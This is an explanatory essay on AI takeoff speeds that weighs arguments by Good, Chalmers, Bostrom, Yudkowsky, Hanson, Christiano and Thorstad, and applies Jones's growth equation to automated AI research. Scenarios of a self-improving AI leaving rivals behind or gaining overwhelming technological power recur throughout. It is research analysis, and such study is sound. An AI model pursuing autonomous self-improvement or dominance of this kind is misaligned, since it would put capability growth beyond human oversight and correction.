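# Fast AI Takeoff or Gradual Maturation: How Marginal Returns Decide Whether Self-Improvement Accelerates

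## What a takeoff is, and what marginal returns have to do with it

Companies that build artificial intelligence use their systems to help with the research that produces better systems. Since the 1960s, people have argued over whether each gain in this feedback loop makes the next one come sooner or later. Progress accelerates if the next gain comes sooner, but it slows down, even when machines do the work, if the next gain comes later because researchers find the easy improvements first and the remaining ones take more work. The answer depends on marginal returns, meaning how much extra progress each additional bit of capability produces.

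A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, informally called "foom", takes days to about a year, and AI's own contribution to AI research drives it. A gradual takeoff takes several years or decades and passes through intermediate stages that outsiders can see. These labels are imprecise because the writers who popularized them were measuring different things.

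### Fast and slow

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Daniel Kokotajlo, who set out these categories for the research group AI Impacts, remarked that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. The duration depends on which points in the process are taken as the start and the end, and Bostrom describes several. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists them in order: machine intelligence passes human level; it reaches a "crossover", after which most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself; one system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation; and it reaches "strong superintelligence".

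In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones without defining intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

"Slow" in this sense is still very fast. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 2008 that the world economy doubled every 15 years or so. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and at that pace the economy would grow more than thirteenfold in 15 years. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the thresholds that other economists have used. William Nordhaus reserved "Singularity" for growth above 20 per cent a year, and Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as more than 30 per cent.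 Christiano's slow takeoff therefore starts at about Nordhaus's threshold and goes on to a year of 100 per cent growth. On Bostrom's scale it would most naturally count as moderate.

A takeoff can be both gradual and fast, if gradual only means free of sudden jumps. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, where every spot on the face is close in height to the spots beside it, but you still would not want to ski down. Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, forecast about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them. He forecast significantly superhuman AI less than a year after that.

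Kokotajlo also checked how unusual a fast takeoff would be in economic history. He generalised Christiano's test and asked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling within a period four times as long. He found two cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for the earlier one are sparse. Every later doubling, including those of the industrial era, followed a slower one. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be nearly unprecedented, but humans did all the research in the periods he examined, so they are a weak guide to one in which AI does some of it.

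World output has its own drawback as a measure. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but contributes little to the economy until it is close to transformative. Output then jumps, and the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test even though the technology developed slowly. Output could also miss a real acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at the skills that AI research needs without a matching gain in the skills that most of the economy pays for. Output would barely change. AI's research ability is therefore a better measure of whether AI is speeding up its own development than output, which reflects that ability late and noisily.

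### Acceleration, speed and extent

Disputes about takeoff tend to run three questions together. Does growth accelerate? How fast is it when acceleration begins? How far does it go?

Growth accelerates, in the sense used here, when its percentage rate keeps rising. Economists call this super-exponential growth. A quantity that triples every year grows very quickly but does not accelerate, because its percentage growth rate is constant. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divided accelerating growth into two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which is the literal meaning of a mathematical singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a Type II formula is best read as a sign that the model will at some point stop describing growth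 accurately.

How fast a takeoff happens is a separate question from whether growth accelerates. An economy whose growth rises from 3 to 4 per cent over a decade is accelerating, but hardly anyone would notice. Some definitions include speed. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill described a "software intelligence explosion" as several years of AI progress compressed into one through software advances alone. Speed depends heavily on how long one round of improvement takes. A loop that needs a months-long training run for each gain cannot run as quickly as one that needs an afternoon of coding.

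Takeoffs also differ in how far they go. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An accelerating process may stop well short of this. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels run at 50 per cent efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. AI that excelled only at improvements of this kind would produce what they call a "growth spurt", an acceleration that soon runs out.

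Marginal returns bear most directly on whether AI progress accelerates. Someone can therefore accept that returns are high enough for acceleration and still expect a gradual takeoff, which is roughly Christiano's position, or a fast one that ends early.

### What goes into AI progress

To understand returns, it helps to know what AI developers put in. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the sources of progress into more computing power and software that uses it better. Each has parts that grow at different rates, and Cunningham and colleagues gathered the available figures.

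Training compute, the computation used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a given level of capability requires, so it doubles when the requirement halves. One simple measure is the computation needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Broader estimates of the efficiency gain range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. They cover more than the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

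Efficiency gains come from research, which requires labour and experimental compute. Research labour is the people who think up and carry out the work. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Researchers use experimental compute to test their ideas. By one estimate, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments. Data, from scraped text to specially written exercises, also contributes to capability, but almost nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on it.

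AI counts as a worker in this list. Running a finished model takes inference compute, so a laboratory that uses models for research must use some of its chips to run them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Using models this way creates a feedback loop. People, experiments and AI models together raise algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency, training compute and data together produce a more capable model, which the laboratory then uses to work on efficiency.

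Nearly all of these inputs have been multiplying every year, which makes the record hard to interpret. Rapid progress in AI is equally compatible with strong feedback and with heavy spending and no feedback at all.

### Elasticity and diminishing returns

Economists express marginal returns as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Suppose ten people on a farm pick 100 kilograms of berries a day. If the farmer hires an eleventh person, labour rises by 10 per cent. If the harvest then rises by 5 per cent, to 105 kilograms, the elasticity of the harvest to labour is about one half. If the elasticity stays at one half, twenty people pick about 141 kilograms, thirty pick about 173, and forty pick 200. Each further group of ten adds less than the last (41 kilograms, then 32, then 27), a pattern called diminishing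 returns. Doubling the harvest on this farm therefore takes four times as many people.

Now suppose the farmer pays the pickers in berries, so that a harvest 1 per cent larger supports 1 per cent more pickers. Those pickers add half a per cent to the harvest, which supports half a per cent more pickers, who add a quarter of a per cent, and the gains keep shrinking towards zero. With an elasticity of 1.2, the original 1 per cent would lead to a gain of 1.2 per cent, then 1.44, and every round would be bigger than the one before. AI research differs because discoveries accumulate, whereas the berries are eaten. AI progress therefore continues even with a weak loop, but its percentage rate falls over time, while a strong loop makes that rate rise.

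Epoch AI describes the two outcomes with terms from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In a "fizzle", a proportional improvement in AI software leads to a smaller proportional improvement in what AI researchers then produce, and in a "foom" it leads to a larger one. (Cotra's "foom" refers to the shape of growth and the older slang to its speed, so growth can be a foom in one sense but not the other.) Chalmers had earlier stated a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the economists' terms, the thesis is that one particular elasticity equals one, which is an empirical claim and may be false.

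Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of the loop in AI is the product of the elasticities of its links. They multiply how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency by how much the discovery of further efficiency gains rises with capability. A strong link can make up for a weak one, but a link near zero breaks the loop however strong the others are. The exact threshold also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate.

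Measuring a percentage change in capability requires a scale, and two are in common use. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The other is the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

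Doubling an ECI score has no particular meaning, unlike doubling a time horizon, which is a length of time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat every ECI point as the same proportional step in capability. This seemingly arbitrary choice changes the individual elasticities, but its effect cancels out when one multiplies them around the whole loop. The narrowness of the tests remains a problem, because they cover only tasks that someone can set and score. A model may improve quickly on those while improving slowly at choosing what to research.

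### "Recursive self-improvement" and a replacement for it

AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers use the term for different things. In a staff note on the economists' paper, METR sorts the uses by how much feedback they require. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Clark, as quoted in Cunningham's collection, has since applied the term to both this "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories.

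*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a machine-learning survey of 1,250 papers, makes a different distinction. It separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard such as a test suite, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers were about the bounded kind. The distinction matters for safety, but either kind of self-improvement could accelerate or stall.

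Two imaginary laboratories show that recursive self-improvement can occur without progress accelerating. In the first, AI writes most of the code, humans choose the projects, and efficiency improves by the same percentage every year. This counts as recursive self-improvement under Karpathy's usage but not under Favaro and Clark's. In the second, AI does everything, but good ideas are running out and progress is slowing. This counts under both usages. In the broad sense of any use of AI capability to produce more AI capability, recursive self-improvement already happens, but that doesn't tell us where it will lead.

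Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop it as a technical term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", a state in which AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They distinguish this from the automation of research. Full automation need not produce acceleration if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, and the definition of acceleration does not require that humans have stopped taking part in research. I. J. Good, in the 1965 paper that began the debate, thought that automating research would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The condition on outside inputs separates the AI's contribution from that of added resources. If a laboratory triples its chips and its models then improve faster, the chips may be the whole explanation, but if the number of chips and people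 stays the same and the pace still picks up, the extra speed has to come from the AI.

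## The original argument for a rapid takeoff and the case for a gradual one

Good's confidence rested on a very short argument. He was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, and concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

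1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The same goes for that second machine and for each of its successors.
6. So machine intelligence climbs far beyond the human level.

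Good wrote down the first three steps and the conclusion, and Chalmers later filled in the fourth and fifth. The first step is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the next two follow. The argument can fail at the fifth. The first machine surpasses its designers by Good's definition, but we don't yet know whether the second machine is a better designer than the first, or by how much. Even if every machine builds a better one, the improvements could shrink so quickly that their total stays small.

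### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a set of premises, so that an opponent has to pick one to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. All three are qualified by "absent defeaters", where defeaters include wars, disasters, and decisions not to build the next system.

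The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people first build AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm once they have it, so those methods extend past the human level. Copying a human brain in software does not obviously do so, because improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original. Chalmers thinks brain copies would still help researchers find a method that extends past the human level.

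Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ requires each system to build a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed proportion. This depends on the proportionality thesis (more intelligence brings at least proportionally more design ability), which he calls the argument's most crucial assumption. When he answered 26 published commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

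Whether the series reaches superintelligence depends heavily on the thesis. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, on some scale where that makes sense. If the series starts at human level and each system builds one that is 10 per cent more intelligent, it gets there in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations follow.

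But the thesis alone doesn't imply a fast takeoff. If each of those 49 generations takes a year, the process lasts half a century, and its percentage growth rate never rises. For it to accelerate, the gains have to be more than proportional or the generations have to get shorter. Chalmers treats shorter generations separately, as a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If designers run on computers and double computing speed every two years of their own time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, and the argument also assumes that everything the designers wait for speeds up along with them.

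Chalmers argues against diminishing returns by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that a modest difference in ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. But this compares two people at one moment, when the computer was ready to be invented, so it is weak evidence that another equal step in ability would achieve as much. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation to build the next system was a more likely obstacle than diminishing returns.

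He also concedes that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Taking logarithms, for example, can turn steady proportional growth into growth that slows down. He responds by allowing only scales that fit our intuitive sense of how far apart two minds are, which is reasonable but leaves much room for dispute.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom turned the same issue into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

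rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. At first the effort comes from the human team. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence, and the speed of the takeoff depends on how recalcitrance changes.

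In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman works through three cases for a system whose intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 per cent a year.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and the system reaches about 2.5 after nine years.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability. The system gains 0.1 every year and reaches 1.9 after nine years.
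- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (in proportion to 1 divided by intelligence), the system reaches 10 after nine years, and the formula gives infinity in the tenth.

All three start from identical conditions, and an observer could hardly tell them apart for the first year or so. We can therefore use the formula to state the question precisely, but not to answer it. Bostrom mentioned Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as a possible case of falling recalcitrance. Hoffman replies that chipmakers kept increasing the resources they put in, so constant effort did not produce the steady doubling. He also cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries whose costs fell exponentially. In those industries, production doubled faster than costs halved.

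### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the most detailed case for a fast takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treats the dispute as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can work on obtaining more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more or better thinking in the next round. The question is whether each round brings a larger improvement than the last.

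He explains this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. He says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium doesn't think. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes until he shut it down.

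It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. If k had been 1.0006 from the "prompt" neutrons alone, which are released immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself without a comparable delay. An AI that rewrites its own code can use the improvement straight away, whereas one that needs better chips has to wait for a factory to make them. He compares an investment that pays 100-fold in a year with one that pays 0.1 per cent in an hour. If the investor can keep reinvesting, the second multiplies the stake about 6,300-fold in a year.

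None of this shows that k is above 1 for AI. Yudkowsky argues from history that it is, but each of his three main pieces of evidence can also be interpreted another way.

**Hominid evolution.** About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each improvement in intelligence were ten times harder to find than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. The human brain also uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being worth much, evolution should have shrunk brains to save energy as they became more efficient. Instead, ours grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that evolution kept getting good returns without foresight, and that a process that becomes more intelligent as it goes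 should do better.

Natural selection may instead have concentrated on brains in the second interval, once hominids competed mainly through intelligence. Those 1.8 million years could then contain far more effective selection for better brains than the 3.2 million before. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened but thinks there is a limit to how much it explains. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Smaller advantages spread more slowly or, more often, disappear, so brain evolution would have stopped if the returns on each improvement had collapsed.

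The other rival reading is that humans owe their position to something that can happen only once. Language lets humans build on each other's discoveries over centuries, which chimpanzees don't do, and most of the gap may come from crossing that threshold. An AI starts past it. Yudkowsky replies that we may have only just crossed it, since people still pass on skills slowly through speech and years of schooling, while an AI could copy a skill outright. That is possible, but we can't tell from the fossil record how far past the threshold we are. I find the evolutionary evidence useful against the extreme view that increasing intelligence always takes exponentially more effort, but not very useful for estimating k.

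Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computing power showed the same pace of growth even after machines became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Under Moore's law, human engineers working at a constant speed had doubled computing speed about every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, each doubling would make the next one come sooner, which is Solomonoff's speed explosion. Yudkowsky doesn't take the arithmetic literally, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. He argues that the old pace depended on human engineers, so there is no reason to expect it to continue once they are replaced.

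Kurzweil suggested on the spot that making better chips might get harder at the same rate as the machines got smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. But Intel spent exponentially more money and researcher time on successive generations of chips, which is some evidence that the difficulty rose. Yudkowsky answers that computing power doubled faster than development costs did, so each increase in effort still produced a larger increase in output. Making chips also required factories and physical tests, which don't run faster when someone thinks faster.

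A chess program's rating on the Elo scale, which is also used for human players, rises only steadily as its computing power grows exponentially. That looks like strong evidence for diminishing returns, but better algorithms raised ratings much more. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion operations a second, about a fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Their ratings imply that Deep Rybka 3 would take about 95 per cent of the points in a match against Deep Blue.

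This evidence can also be read in other ways. Human programmers made those improvements, and a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs, so there was no self-improvement loop to observe. The hardware evidence is ambiguous because of Chalmers's problem of scale. Elo is roughly logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by about ten. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed number of points, it also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which no longer looks like diminishing returns.

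### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to build tools that help it build better tools and to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work.

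Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart saw that computers could help people make better computer tools, and he assembled a skilled team to pursue the idea. In 1968, his team demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team was extremely well placed to achieve runaway improvement, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

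*Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, generalizes the argument. If large systems of interacting parts tend to improve smoothly, a system made of such systems should improve more smoothly still, and the world economy most smoothly of all, because a breakthrough in one part is averaged with everything else happening in the system.

Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work, which he called "recursivity". A computer mouse saves an engineer some time without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own algorithms changes the system that does the inventing. Hanson wasn't sure that he understood the term, and he didn't see why AIs should build up a larger advantage than human teams with good tools. I think Yudkowsky is right that Engelbart's loop was weak, because people whose brains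 hadn't changed still did most of the work. That answers Engelbart's case but not the point about small insights, because an AI might also need thousands of them and might have to get most of them from elsewhere.

Hanson also expected rapid growth. He used earlier changes in the pace of growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, to estimate that the next change would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to a month. Yudkowsky thought that this method, if anything, underestimated the effect. Hanson had modelled an economy that can copy human-level minds, but Yudkowsky expected larger, faster and especially better-designed minds to matter more than extra copies, just as no number of chimpanzees adds up to one human scientist. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible. They disagreed more about where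 the growth would happen than about how fast it would be.

### One project or the whole economy

In a local takeoff, one project improves so quickly that it leaves all the others behind, while in an economy-wide takeoff many projects improve together. Whether leaders pull away depends on whether their improvements spread to others, as two of Yudkowsky's examples illustrate. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3, in large part because China could import knowledge that other countries had already produced. But chimpanzees never caught up with hominids, because the genes behind better brains didn't cross from one species to the other.

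Yudkowsky expected AI to resemble the chimpanzee case. He thought that AI designs would be too different to share improvements, that leading projects would keep secrets, and that very high returns would turn a lead of days into one that rivals could not close. He also said he had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view. Chess programs had improved faster after programmers began to share their code, and this persuaded him that an economy-wide takeoff was at least conceivable.

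Hoffman adds that even if returns are high, self-improvement gives an AI a compounding lead only if it is the AI's fastest way to progress. If the AI could progress faster by trading with others, its progress would depend on theirs. He models an AI that needs both software, which it writes, and hardware, which it buys with money it earns. How it should divide its effort depends only on how much each input contributes to its intelligence. If the two contribute equally, the AI should devote half its effort to earning money for hardware, whatever the hardware costs, so it needs a prosperous economy to sell to.

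Secrecy also affects whether the same returns on research lead to one dominant project or a crowded race. If projects license their algorithms to each other, anyone with enough money can build an AI near the frontier, and a single winner is unlikely. If the best algorithms stay private and most of the gains come from them, the situation is again close to the one Yudkowsky describes.

### Weaker versions come first

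Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, alongside his definition of "slow", and his argument doesn't depend on low returns. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something, he argued, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. If the task is valuable, many people will be trying, and the slightly worse AI will already be in use. He applied this to self-improvement too, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. By the time a system could drive an intelligence explosion alone, weaker ones would already have sped up research and much of the economy.

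The obvious counterexample to a gradual takeoff is the human lineage, which went from unremarkable to dominating the planet in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so their weakness at these is little evidence of how hard such abilities are to improve. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they should capture the gains along the way.

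Yudkowsky had already given a reason to expect something more abrupt. He argued that a mind improving itself without outside help either gets stuck or breaks through, and that the range where it makes slow, steady progress need not be wide. A smooth increase in ability can take it from getting stuck to breaking through, just as a small movement of a control rod took Fermi's reactor from a reaction that levels off to one that keeps growing.

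The reactor example also supports Christiano. Each time Fermi's team pulled the rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and settled at a higher level. Below the threshold of k = 1, a loop of this kind multiplies whatever comes in from outside by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Anyone who approaches the threshold in small steps therefore sees the multiplier climb, while a single step from 0.5 to 1.1 gives almost no warning. So the disagreement is about how large the steps between successive AI systems are, compared with the distance to the threshold.

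One of Yudkowsky's examples has since turned out to favour Christiano's view. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI learns to predict protein structures late in its intelligence explosion, on the way to overwhelming technological power. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that couldn't improve itself, largely solved the problem for single proteins. This shows that an ability he placed near the end of the explosion could arrive early and separately, though it doesn't refute the claim about general self-improvement.

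### Objections to the growth premise

Unlike Christiano, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that self-improvement will produce sustained acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. He considers sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders have offered too little evidence for it.

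Defenders can answer that every forecast needs a growth curve. Yudkowsky remarks that each argument for an explosion can be negated to give an argument against one, and that not all of the negations would survive the same scrutiny. That is fair, but the prediction that growth will keep accelerating through many rounds is more specific than the prediction that it will slow down at some point, so it needs more support.

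One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is better evidence than anything in the 2008 debate, and it shows that a fixed team could not have kept Moore's law going, but it does not rule out acceleration. Doubling every two years for four decades makes chips about a million times as dense, which is far more than the 18-fold increase in researchers. If the researchers had been programs whose number or speed rose in step with chip density, there would have been more than enough research effort to keep the doublings going.

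This reply assumes that a million times the computing power yields roughly a million times the research, but another objection denies this. Performance in many fields, including chess and weather forecasting, has improved only steadily while computing power grew exponentially, so Thorstad expects intelligence to lag far behind hardware. Yudkowsky replies that hardware was never the main source of progress, and Deep Rybka supports his claim for chess. The two objections are much stronger together. Chip research greatly improved chips, but if better chips add little intelligence, each round of self-improvement may still be smaller than the last.

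Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, where one slow part of the research holds up the rest, and to physical limits on computing. Chalmers had conceded that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource. But he thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+, and that it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence. The coincidence argument is a good reason to doubt a ceiling near the human level, but it doesn't address bottlenecks, which can slow progress long before it nears any ceiling.

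### Which of these disputes measurement could settle

Several of these disagreements are about measurable quantities. One is the strength of the loop, which can be measured, at least for research that people and machines are doing now, by tracking the effort going in and the improvement coming out. Another is the size of the steps between successive AI systems. A third is the time rivals need to catch up with a leader, which determines whether a takeoff is local or economy-wide. Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on this last point than the tone of their debate suggests. When Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull ahead, such as secrecy and the importance of a few crucial design choices, Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added some of his own.

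Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to use past data to forecast a situation that has never occurred. Hanson favoured the "outside view", forecasting from how similar cases turned out and distrusting detailed stories about why this one is different. Yudkowsky answered with the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of forecasts based on past regularities. A relation between inflation and unemployment had held while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, and it shifted once the Federal Reserve stopped. In the same way, a trend that human researchers produced may not hold once machines replace them.

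The participants disagreed about which data apply, so more data wouldn't have ended the argument. Kurzweil compared the expected change to Moore's law, Hanson compared it to the spread of farming, and one commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. No measurement can determine which comparison is right. Choosing a scale for intelligence raises a similar problem, though measuring something narrower, such as how much research a system can do, avoids some of it.

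Nobody can observe whether returns measured near the human level will hold far above it until a system gets there. As a partial remedy, Yudkowsky proposed writing down each theory's return curve and checking it against what has already happened. A curve on which returns diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion might also imply that human engineers could never have kept up Moore's law, and since they did, that curve would be wrong. A curve that passes this test could still turn sharply upward somewhere beyond the human level.

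## The growth equation that separates acceleration from slowdown

Yudkowsky wanted each side of the debate to write down its return curve. The economist Charles Jones had published one in 1995 for technology in general, and economists now apply it to AI. The equation has two exponents. One describes how much a larger research effort speeds up discovery, and the other describes how much harder improvements get as a field advances. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when the first exponent is larger than the second and slows down when it is smaller.

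### Jones's model

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, L the amount of research effort, and δ a constant for how productive each researcher is. Jones's equation is then

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where ^ means "to the power of". The left-hand side is an absolute gain. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to work with:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

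The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Economists usually assume a lower value because researchers sometimes try the same idea and spend time coordinating. Doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 62 per cent if λ is 0.7, and by 23 per cent if λ is 0.3.

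The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". If β is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on how far the field has come. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent unless research effort rises. Past discoveries still help, because the same doubling raises the absolute yearly gain by 41 per cent.

So with a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth keeps falling. Cunningham and colleagues report that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to sustain steady growth. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by noting that better technology had also supported an exponentially growing population, which supplied the extra researchers.

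For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the two exponents determine how much extra effort is needed. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A requires 64 per cent more effort if λ = 0.7, and 3.2 times as much effort if λ = 0.3. Each doubling of effort sustains λ/β doublings of efficiency, which is 1.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Researchers can estimate this returns ratio, r = λ/β, from past growth in efficiency and effort without knowing λ and β separately.

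### What changes when AI does the research

A laboratory that relies on people has to hire more of them to increase L. If its AI can do the same research as a person, better software has the same effect as hiring. An AI that needs half as much computation can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. AI labour is therefore the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

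Substituting this into the growth formula gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With δ and C fixed, only A can change the growth rate. The rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Growth therefore accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1. In Jones's original form, A now has the exponent 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates when that exponent is above 1.

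In the earlier examples, each doubling of A also doubles research effort. With λ = 0.7, steady growth requires only 1.64 times as much effort per doubling, so growth speeds up. With λ = 0.3, it requires 3.2 times as much, so growth slows down.

Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips running better tools for designing chips. Those tools still need an engineer, whereas the equation above assumes that AI can replace the researcher completely.

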